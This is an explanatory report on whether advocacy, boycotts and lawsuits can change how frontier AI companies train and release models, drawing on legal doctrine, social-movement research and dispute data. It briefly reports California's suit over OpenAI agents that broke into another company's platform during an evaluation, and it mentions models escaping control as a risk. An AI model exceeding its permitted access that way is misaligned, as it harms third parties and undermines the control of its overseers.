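# Whether civil-society pressure and litigation at home can shape frontier AI development

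## What development, deployment and public pressure mean here

Civil-society pressure on artificial intelligence (AI) companies is the attempt by people outside government and business to change what those companies do. It comes from advocacy groups, unions, residents' groups, professional bodies and protest movements. People and firms who believe an AI company has harmed them can also use the courts to apply pressure, as can public prosecutors such as the attorneys general of US states. All of these groups aim at the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most of those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, so most of the evidence comes from American courts, workplaces and towns.

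Development means making a model, which includes choosing its data and computing power, training it, testing it, and deciding whether to train it at all. A company that abandons a planned training run has changed development. Deployment means releasing a model or putting it to use, including setting rules on who may use it and for what, such as barring children from a chatbot. Campaigners and courts have brought about changes to deployment like that age limit. It is much less clear that they can change development, partly because outsiders see so little of how companies make these models.

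### How a company makes a frontier model

The first stage is funding, and most of the money goes to compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and another $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Outsiders can follow this stage fairly well because share filings are public and data centres are hard to hide.

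Developers and hired data workers gather training data, including text and images, from across the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes companies' disclosures about training data as limited and inconsistent. An author whose books were used may therefore have no way of knowing.

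The first large training run, or pre-training, turns this material into a base model with broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but it is a smaller part of the work than people tend to assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated data and unreleased models. The estimated share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual calculations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, a company settles much of what a model will be in experiments that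 outsiders don't hear about.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training needs less compute than the first run but more human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, once seen as finishing work, and from letting models compute for longer while answering, and less from size alone.

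Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, and in 2025 twelve of them published or updated plans for managing such risks. Most of this is still voluntary, and outsiders mainly learn what companies choose to publish.

Staff may meanwhile use the model inside the company. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Internal use therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of the two definitions, because the company is both using a model and building the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out this stage as especially obscure to the public and policymakers.

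Before release, engineers build the model into a product by adding a chat window, web access and filters that block certain requests or answers. Customers then use it through the company's servers or, if it is an "open-weight" model, download it. The company cannot recall downloaded copies. After release, users, journalists and researchers can examine what the system does. The company keeps adjusting it, usually by further fine-tuning, without repeating the initial training run.

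### How pressure becomes a cost or an order

A company can ignore an argument, but it has a harder time ignoring a bill and cannot lawfully ignore a court order. The usual kinds of public pressure differ considerably in how they turn arguments into bills or court orders.

| Pressure | What it costs the company | What would bind the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuit | Legal fees, managers' time, exposure of internal documents, possible damages | A judgment or an enforceable settlement |
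| Complaint to a regulator | An investigation, perhaps a fine | A regulator's order or a formal undertaking |
| Strike or refusal to work | Delay, and the loss of staff to rivals | An agreement with the workforce |
| Boycott | Lost sales, harder recruitment | Nothing, unless the company signs something |
| Protest | Bad publicity, attention from politicians | Nothing directly |
| Local vote | Delay, or a move to a dearer site | A refused permit or a moratorium (a temporary legal ban) |
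| Lobbying | Money and effort spent on counter-lobbying | A new law |

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrowed a definition of bargaining power from labour economics that fits most of the table: the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield applied it to AI researchers. They were so scarce that newcomers with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so losing them hurt employers. One customer who cancels a subscription has almost no such power, though a million might have a lot.

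A company also weighs what it would lose by giving in against what it would lose by resisting. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes, that this comparison can matter more than how visible a campaign is. It would take far more pressure to make a company give up a model on which it has staked its position against rivals than to make it add an age check, which costs little.

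Some pressure reaches AI companies through investors. City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* reports that copyright suits increasingly influence how investors judge the risk of AI companies. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts thought Anthropic faced much less legal uncertainty over copyright than OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* recounts a CNBC report, published before Anthropic's filing appeared, that the company would list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that depends on outside capital has reason to care about how investors see these risks, but disclosing them to shareholders is a legal precaution and weak evidence that anyone changed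 a training plan.

### What a court can order

Damages, the most familiar remedy, require the loser to pay money for harm already done. A company that can afford them is free to carry on. A $100 million award would be less than a thousandth of what Anthropic has raised, so damages alter development mainly when they are enormous or when many more claims could follow.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Even after winning a case, a claimant in an American court must meet the Supreme Court's test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) to get one. The claimant must show an irreparable injury that money cannot compensate for, and the judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A company can argue that halting a model would hurt millions of users who have done nothing wrong. Judges can issue a preliminary injunction before deciding who is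 right, but the claimant has to show a good chance of winning.

Abatement is a remedy for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right or safety that the public shares. A judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it or pay for the clean-up. In California, for instance, a court ordered former makers of lead paint to pay into a fund for removing it from homes. Abatement appeals to public prosecutors because it can prevent future harm, but it is uncertain how far judges will apply an old doctrine about blocked roads and foul air to software.

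Deletion is the remedy that affects development most. US copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a training dataset. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, goes further and requires a company to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, has secured such orders mostly through settlements, so judges have had few chances to define the limits of these orders.

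Few civil suits reach trial, but a claimant can gain a good deal without one. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant internal documents, the claimant's lawyers may read about data sources and test results that the company never published. In a settlement, the company may also agree to terms that no judge would have imposed.

All of this requires a claimant whom the court will hear. In US federal courts, a private claimant must show a concrete injury, already suffered or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over those flags for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses, but refused them for the other 6,332 because the bureau had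 kept their misleading files to itself. Similarly, people may well have reason to fear an untested or dangerous model that has never left the company, but such a model has usually not injured anyone yet.

There are exceptions, and they include much of the interesting litigation. A rights holder can say that the injury happened when the company copied the work, before any model existed. Generator noise affects people living beside a data centre regardless of what its chips are being used for. Public prosecutors enforcing state law generally need no injury of their own, and a test can cause harm outside the company running it, as in California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over agents that broke into another company's platform during an evaluation.

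### Collingridge's dilemma

The late arrival of injuries is an example of a broader problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still redirect a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms, workers and customers have adapted to the technology and will defend it.

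The early half of the dilemma applies to frontier models with some force. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, so even the developer may not know what it is about to release. The evidence for the later half is more mixed. A car design stays on the road for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models often, and harm from one model can in principle change the training of its successor. But the data centres, long chip contracts and investor expectations of growth behind the models do become entrenched. Collingridge advised keeping options open and choosing technologies that people can correct later. As Genus and Stirling explain it, that favours many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure, and frontier AI has moved towards the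 latter.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review survey of some forty years of regulation, found that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, because they could understand the harm without understanding the technology. They also did well in civil aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of technically competent organisations could build safety into equipment and routine. They struggled with diffuse, expansive and loosely defined capabilities, like those of a general-purpose AI model. A data centre's demand for electricity and water is a familiar kind of effect, so neighbours can object before it is built, while people worried about what the models inside might do have much less evidence to point to.

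### A scale for measuring change

"The company responded" can mean anything from a press release to a cancelled model. The outcomes fall on a scale of four steps, in order of how far they reach into development:

1. No change. The company wins, waits, or pays and carries on.
2. Change in use. It alters who may use the model, where, or for what.
3. Change in product design or post-training. It adds filters or warnings, or retrains the model's behaviour, but keeps the same base model.
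4. Change in data, scale, testing or the decision to train.

Post-training is, strictly speaking, part of development, but it is placed beside product design here because a company can redo it on a finished base model at moderate cost. That makes it much easier to concede than a dataset or a training run. The order reflects depth, not importance. As more capability comes from post-training, a change there could matter more than a small deletion from the data.

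A change counts as an effect of pressure only if the company would probably have acted otherwise without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but internal plans that predate a lawsuit are good evidence of what the company would have done, and so is the conduct of rivals that weren't sued. Timing alone is poor evidence, since companies revise their products constantly. The test can also miss some effects, because a company that quietly drops a plan for fear of being sued leaves little evidence of it.

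Larkfield, an invented company, has a chatbot that has coached several teenagers into dangerous diets, and their parents sue. If Larkfield only pays them, whatever the amount, that counts as no change. If it bars users under 18, it has changed use. If it retrains the chatbot to refuse diet coaching, it has changed post-training. If it removes pro-starvation forums from the data for its next model, or will not start training until it has a working test for this kind of harm, the parents have reached the fourth step. But suppose a memo found in discovery shows that, six months before the suit, Larkfield's engineers had already scheduled the removal of those forums because the forums were making the model worse at everything else. Then the parents did not cause the change in the data, and their lawsuit counts as no change on this scale.

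## Four answers to the question and who gives them

People give four main answers when asked whether outside pressure can change how companies develop AI. Some expect it to change little besides how people use models. Some think it changes development by making it more expensive. Others believe that only organised power or law can redirect a technology, and a fourth group thinks pressure at home does more harm than good. Much of the reasoning comes from older disputes over civil rights, dangerous products and factory machinery, so it doesn't always apply to frontier AI.

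### Pressure changes how people use models, and little else

The argument is short:

1. Outsiders notice a model's harms when people use it, so they complain about uses.
2. Courts need an injury before they will act, and most injuries also come from use.
3. A company can give up one use, or one group of users, for little money and go on training.
4. So a company under pressure will give up the use and keep the training run.

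The premises hold up fairly well, with the obvious exception of copyright, where the injury comes before the model. Negligence law gives them some extra support. Weil, a law professor, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence is the only route to liability clearly open under current law. Courts examine negligence narrowly. If a driver runs someone over, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects that courts likewise won't scrutinize the decision to train a poorly understood model, provided the developer ran the standard tests.

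The best-known case against relying on courts is *The Hollow Hope* (1991), in which the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg concluded that most famous victories in the US Supreme Court had produced only a modest part of the change the winners wanted. His main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, after which Southern schools hardly changed for a decade. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg credits Congress and the president with the desegregation that followed. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let officials cut off federal money to segregated districts, and they were willing to do so.

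*Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?* (Dixon, 2024), a review of the book's third edition, sets out the theory behind this. Constitutional rights have limits, judges depend on the other branches of government, and courts lack the tools to design and carry out policies. A ruling can still bring change if someone outside the court rewards compliance or punishes defiance, if the market can put the ruling into effect, or if people who were already willing to act can use it to justify acting. That last condition could matter at AI companies, where some staff already want slower or more careful training and might welcome a judgment they could cite.

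But Rosenberg's theory is narrower than many of his readers assume. It concerns lawsuits that try to extend basic rights or goods to large groups nationwide. He expressly excludes ordinary injury claims, and he writes that litigation over asbestos, cars and tobacco affected which products Americans could buy, their prices and their safety. Parents who sue over a chatbot are in much the same position as those claimants. Rosenberg's theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that a court could slow a whole industry against the wishes of Congress and the president, but it offers little support for doubting that lawsuits change products.

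Michael McCann, a scholar of law and social movements, thinks Rosenberg also measures the wrong thing. His *Rights at Work* draws on interviews with more than 140 union and feminist activists in over a dozen campaigns for pay equity, the principle that jobs mostly done by women should pay as much as comparable jobs mostly done by men. The courts often failed to correct the discrimination, but the lawsuits gave activists a language of rights for defining and pressing their demands. His later essay *Law, Litigation, and the Politics of Social Movements* divides the movement's history into four stages. The first is organising around a claim, which a case can help with even if it loses. The others are using legal threats to change policy, fighting over enforcement, and leaving something for later movements to build on.

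Rosenberg replies that he looked for such indirect effects in press coverage, opinion polls and the motives of civil rights activists, and found little. He suspects that lawyers invoke them to console themselves after victories that changed nothing. He also thinks that close studies of single movements are hard to generalise from. McCann accepts that courts alone can seldom compel large changes quickly, so the two disagree mainly about indirect effects, which affects how to count AI cases. If McCann is right, a lawsuit that an AI company wins could still lead years later to a union contract or a statute that changes training, and a tally of verdicts would miss it. If Rosenberg is right, campaigners would often have done better to spend the money on organising.

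Dixon adds a point that neither of them stresses, that how judges word their orders matters. Research on courts outside the United States suggests that orders to governments work better with concrete deadlines and continued monitoring. Something similar may well be true of orders to companies.

### Pressure changes development by making it more expensive

Injury lawyers and economists start from the risks that training and deploying a frontier model creates for other people. A developer that doesn't bear those risks will take too many of them. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the law should make developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, such as filtering data, testing for longer or delaying a training run. The company compares those costs itself,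 so the judge doesn't have to understand the training run.

Economists often propose taxing harms like this, such as carbon emissions. Weil thinks a tax would work badly for AI because nobody can say how much risk a given training decision adds. After harm occurs, though, people should often be able to trace it to a particular system and its maker.

Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as the keeper of a pet tiger does. Negligence law rewards a company for taking well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so Weil wants a rule that also rewards companies for finding better methods. He would add compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Because a company could never pay for a true catastrophe it had caused, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating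 Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. A talk that Harvard (2026) advertised for February 2026 set out the same proposals.

Weil acknowledges that most of this is not current law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual loss. He prefers legislation to waiting for judges, because companies respond to the liability they expect, and case law may develop too slowly to shape those expectations. He has therefore shown that lawsuits could influence AI development if lawmakers first changed the rules. That puts him closer than his title suggests to the people who think only law can influence it.

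Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would give injury law a supporting role until proper regulation arrives. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms or keep up with the technology, and they worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits, and that regulators would have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information. The first part of that reply holds only if courts estimate the risks roughly correctly, which would be hard for a jury when the disaster in question didn't happen. Weil concedes that liability does little if small accidents rarely come before big ones, or if the chain of causes is too long for any court to follow.

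*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that negligence law can already apply to serious risks that arise during development, such as a model being stolen or escaping control. Its precedent is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost without one. American courts can therefore require more care than is usual in an industry.

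They then turn to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It suggests having a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system whose risks are unacceptable. Many leading companies seem to have no such plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies may already be in breach of their duty. A court could agree, but the agency tells companies to apply its guidance as best suits their needs, which makes it a weak basis for a legal duty. The tugboat case also reached a court only because somebody had lost cargo. It is unclear whether a judge would follow Weil's example of the large car or the case of the tugboat's missing radio, and the answer greatly affects how far existing law can reach into training.

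The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, says it has already helped launch cases against OpenAI, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over psychological and social harms. Its *Policy in Action* describes these as attempts to set precedents on product liability, the design of AI systems and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A precedent on design would also bind companies that had not been sued. But the most direct result would be a change in product design or post-training, which falls well short of a decision about whether to train a model.

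### Only organised power or law redirects a technology

A company that pays damages still chooses what to build next, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think the real problem lies in that choice. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that a technology has no fixed path and that whoever holds power steers it to suit themselves. In an excerpt published by MIT Sloan, they blame corporate power for moving technology "excessively toward automation, surveillance, data collection, and advertising". They write that, to restore shared prosperity, society has to redirect technology towards tools that complement what people can do.

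Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, states the idea more formally as a "utility-technology possibilities frontier". Each technology lets a society distribute resources in a different range of ways, and institutions affect both which technology a society ends up with and how it divides the proceeds. Applied to AI companies, this suggests that a damages award redistributes money within the range the present technology allows, but leaves the same people choosing the next technology.

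The Irish Times (2023) quotes the book's three remedies for changing that choice: "altering the narrative, building countervailing powers", and technical, regulatory and policy solutions. Countervailing powers are organisations, such as unions and civil-society groups, that are strong enough to bargain with companies. Acemoglu and Johnson see a precedent in the American progressive era, about a century ago. Global Policy's *Book Review* is positive about the programme but finds it "a bit thin on the politics" that might bring it about, which is a serious gap for anyone using the theory to make predictions. A successful campaign is also easily labelled organised power in hindsight, so a fair test needs criteria set beforehand. A union contract or a statute would count, but a payment to one family or a company's change to its own policy after bad press would not.

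The pause movement applies similar thinking to frontier models. Its members want companies to stop training more powerful systems, and don't expect them to stop unless a large public movement or a government makes them. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, one of the movement's main groups, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". He thinks it is a mistake to divide AI companies into good and bad, because all of them are in the same race. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest would be too easy to ignore.

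Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, draws hope from the British campaign against slavery, which defeated a trade deeply embedded in the economy. The ban on the trade came twenty years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and ending slavery itself took roughly another thirty. Transformer points out that this is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. The movement to pause AI is also small. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

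Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, proposes a broad coalition of people who fear extinction and people who care more about bias, fraud and monopoly. The two groups have often been at odds, and Tran thinks this split has left those who want to go faster without effective opposition. Tran's model is the United Packinghouse Workers of America, a union whose Black and white meat-packers overcame divisions their employers had exploited, and fought together for better wages and conditions in the 1940s. Tran also wants the government to separate chip makers from cloud companies, and cloud companies from model developers. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has long made a related case against concentrated power in the industry. Breaking up the supply of compute would affect AI development directly, but it would take an act of Congress or years of competition cases.

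The evidence for the coalition is weaker than the argument for it. Tran's best example is the 2025 defeat of a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which drew opponents from both the left and the populist right. That victory preserved the states' freedom to pass laws but did not change how anyone trains a model. The 2023 call by prominent researchers and executives for a six-month pause on advanced training was less organised and did worse, as the companies went on to release ever larger models.

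### Pressure at home misfires

Critics of domestic pressure make several complaints, not all of which are consistent with each other. The one heard most often in Washington is that if American campaigners slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on, the world gets much the same technology at much the same time, and the United States loses its lead. Tran attributes this outlook to the White House's AI Action Plan, which she reads as treating AI as a race to win, and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* presents AI development as both a moral duty and a competitive necessity. The argument holds only if rivals would carry on at the same pace and the pressure would slow companies at home. Weil also takes seriously the risk of companies moving abroad. He notes that foreign developers would remain liable for injuring people in countries with strict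 rules, but that a court may be unable to collect from a company with few assets there.

Andreessen argues that developing AI is a moral duty because useful work goes undone without it. Critics of public pressure usually cite nuclear power as a warning, along with genetically modified crops in Europe. Weil wants more liability for AI, but he too thinks that American regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power, even though it has proved much safer than coal or gas. The comparison supports the critics on one point, that a public burden can stop a technology at the construction stage. Weil doesn't think it settles the question for AI, because engineers knew how to make reactors safe and nobody yet knows how to do that for very capable AI.

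Some of the critics share the campaigners' fears. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, argued in September 2025 against building a mass movement for AI safety. He expects crude messages to dominate it and unworkable proposals to "muddy the policy conversation", and he worries that policymakers will associate serious organisations with cranks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. Her group's research on Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, suggests that an unpopular protest can still help its cause. The public disliked the tactics, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue and moderate groups won policy changes.

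The subtlest complaint is that companies respond to pressure with measures that can also weaken regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways in which techniques that companies present as protective can do this. Companies can use them to move work outside existing rules, for example by training on synthetic (artificially generated) data, to which privacy and consent requirements may not apply. They can also use them to influence rules that don't exist yet. Safety testing, which campaigners had wanted, became part of the case for waiting when California proposed a law on frontier models in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science of testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had similarly urged the US government to concentrate on helping such tests mature.

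Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques protect no one, and their examples can't show that legislators would have acted sooner without the techniques. There is also some evidence on the other side. After California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, Anthropic endorsed a milder successor the next year, though other large companies opposed it.

Their example of synthetic data also counts against the view that pressure only ever changes how AI is used. A company that switches to synthetic data to escape a privacy law has changed what it trains on. Campaigners may not have wanted that result, but it is a change in development, and so is moving a training run abroad. Most versions of the argument that pressure misfires are based on the assumption that it can affect development, and the dispute is over whether the effect is good.

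### When companies give in

Research on corporate campaigns offers a way to compare these views, because it asks what a company gains and loses by conceding. Activists have often turned to companies after giving up on governments. Michael Brune of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, said that "Companies were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were". Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, quote him and then model a campaign as an offer with a threat attached. The company gives in only if

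profit after conceding + reward ≥ profit from carrying on − harm.

The reward might be public praise or a promise to leave the company alone in future. The harm might be a boycott, a damaged reputation or trouble raising money. Larkfield, the invented company with the diet-coaching chatbot, might lose $20 million in profit by barring teenagers. If campaigners can credibly threaten $50 million of damage, the company will comply. If they instead demand that it delay its next model by six months, which would cost it $2 billion, the same threat will not work.

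Activists know this and choose their demands accordingly. In one example, Baron and Diermeier assume that each step of change costs the company a fixed amount and that threats and rewards get steadily harder for activists to supply. If each step becomes ten times as expensive for the company, the activists' best demand shrinks to a hundredth of its former size. The same leverage now produces only a tenth as much change, and because it achieves less, activists supply only a tenth as much of it. So if the record contains many concessions over use and few over training, the reason may be that pressure can't change training, or that sensible campaigners seldom ask for anything so expensive.

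Activists can also put pressure on a company through its customers. The Rainforest Action Network wanted to end logging in old-growth forests, but the timber companies had no famous brands to attack, so it targeted shops that sold or used the wood. Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's agreed to stop, and Lowe's did so before the group had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, a timber company facing the loss of those customers, then agreed to stop logging old-growth forests. Frontier AI companies also depend on business customers, cloud providers and lenders, but few of these have an obvious substitute, whereas a shop can switch to another timber supplier.

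The Rainforest Action Network also pressured banks over environmentally damaging projects they financed. After Citigroup conceded, its chief executive offered to telephone the group's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. In the model, a company that has conceded earns less than its rivals, so it wants them to carry the same burden. AI companies have a similar reason to prefer a conditional pause to stopping alone. In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop training stronger models if its main rivals credibly do so too.

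The best figures on boycotts come from the sociologist Brayden King, who studied 133 American boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that about a quarter won a concession (Kellogg School, *Boycotts and the bottom line*, 2011). The sample included only boycotts covered by five national newspapers, so the overall success rate is probably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how large the concessions were. In one example from King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson had called racist and promised to increase its spending on minority businesses by 35%, but it didn't have to change its cars.

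Boycotts rarely hurt sales much. They work mainly by damaging reputations, and press attention predicts their success better than the number of participants does, King said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). Share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. King's earlier study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), found that coverage had more effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. By 2017 there were so many boycotts that he suspected companies might do better to wait for the public to lose interest.

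This applies only partly to AI, because private companies have no share price to fall. Reputation may still matter a great deal to companies that compete for scarce researchers and cautious business customers. But King also found that boycotts of highly admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists make bigger demands of companies they expect to give in. If AI follows the same pattern, pressure will fall hardest on the companies that most emphasize their own caution, and could slow them relative to less careful rivals.

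### What would settle the disagreement

Arguments about incentives can't decide between these views without knowing what companies actually did. The disagreement comes down to seven questions of fact:

1. Did earlier campaigns over bias, surveillance and jobs change more than use? If companies withdrew products but went on building the same systems, that favours the view that pressure stops there.
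2. Do copyright and privacy cases change the data that companies train on? Of all lawsuits, these should be among the likeliest to reach development.
3. Do lawsuits over injuries and public safety change how companies build and test models? Weil thinks current law mostly leaves the decision to train alone, and Kierans and colleagues think it already reaches further.
4. Does opposition to data centres limit the computing power available for training, or do companies simply build somewhere else?
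5. Can employees and protesters change what companies train? They would have to threaten losses on the scale of a delayed model, which is far more than most boycotts have managed.
6. Does public concern become law that binds development? Acemoglu and Johnson's programme depends on it, and so does most of Weil's.
7. Does pressure move development abroad or out of public view? If it does, campaigners could succeed in changing how companies develop AI and leave the public no safer.

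## Whether campaigns over bias, surveillance and jobs changed more than use

Earlier campaigns against AI systems mostly changed how people used them, but a few changed the systems themselves. In the clearest case, three companies improved their models within seven months of learning that outside researchers had found the models much worse at classifying dark-skinned women than light-skinned men. But nearly all these campaigns were about systems built for a single task, such as matching faces or ranking job applicants, which are easier to change than a frontier model.

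### Forty-three disputes

Pi and colleagues assembled the broadest collection of cases, 43 in all. They found 296 results by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", then added cases from the press and two earlier studies. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer taught them anything.

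As they acknowledge, this favours disputes that attracted publicity. It probably favours successful ones too, because one of the two academic studies examined how institutions come to abandon algorithms. So the collection is useful for seeing how disputes unfold, but not for estimating how often campaigners win.

The challengers were people harmed by a system, advocacy groups, unions and other professional bodies, and regulators without the power to settle the matter themselves. Harmed individuals usually complained or sued afterwards, while unions often acted before anyone was hurt. Some challenged a single decision, such as an arrest after a false face match. Others challenged a system's design, its purpose, the institution's secrecy about it, or the data centre behind it. Complaints tended to widen as people learned more about how the decision had been made.

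Institutions resisted in six main ways:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.
- They denied the harm or played it down. An American eating-disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which it soon had to shut down.
- They disputed anyone's right to challenge them, for example by claiming a legal exemption.
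- They defended the algorithm as fairer or more efficient than people.
- They withheld information, often as a trade secret.
- They conceded slowly or in part. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2025 a court held the state in contempt because it still hadn't finished.

Pi and colleagues divide the outcomes into relief for individuals, changes to the system, wider reforms of policy or practice, and little or no change. These categories don't separate use from development, so the table below places each dispute at the deepest point it reached on the four-step scale, based on the case summaries in their appendix.

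| Deepest step reached | Disputes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change, or none yet | 17 | The 2023 letter calling for a pause in training; Workday's hiring software |
| Change in use | 14 | San Francisco's ban on face recognition; Stanford's algorithm for allocating vaccines |
| Change in product design or post-training | 9 | Air Canada's chatbot; the software in Cruise's robotaxis |
| Change in data, scale, testing or the decision to build | 3 | Anthropic's pirated books; a New Zealand model for predicting risks to children; a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri |

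Some of these placements are debatable, and the summaries don't prove that pressure caused every change. Still, 31 of the 43 disputes changed nothing beyond how systems were used. The three that led to the deepest changes have little in common. Anthropic agreed to destroy a dataset, a New Zealand minister stopped her own department's project, and a town board changed its land-use rules.

Only six of the disputes involved the makers of today's large generative models. One ended in Anthropic's settlement, and another led Character.AI to stop open-ended chats for users under 18. The other four were a suit over personal data, complaints by Japanese publishers, a hunger strike and the pause letter. None of these four had changed what the companies did by the time of the study.

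Pi and colleagues found that five conditions helped campaigns succeed: people could trace the harm to somebody, a coalition kept the dispute in public view, the institution had a cheap alternative, some authority could enforce a result, and campaigners connected individual cases to a broader problem. Strength in one couldn't make up for the lack of another. Tracing the harm mattered most early on, and enforcement mattered most after a victory.

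The British government's exam algorithm met most of these conditions. In 2020 it downgraded nearly 40% of A-level results, the grades that decide university places. The government dropped it within days of the protests because it could use teachers' assessments instead. São Paulo's metro kept its face recognition system, and Google kept a cloud contract with the Israeli government despite opposition from its own staff. In both disputes, as with the pause letter, the harm lay mostly in the future and campaigners were asking the institution to give up something it badly wanted to keep. A campaign to stop a frontier training run faces both of these problems.

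### An audit that changed the models

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that classified faces as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them to software developers, who built them into other products. Two widely used test sets were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well on them while often failing on darker-skinned people. The researchers made a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

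The table gives the error rates from the 2017 test. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst groups in that test and in a repeat in August 2018.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 21 points | 2 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34 points | 17 points |
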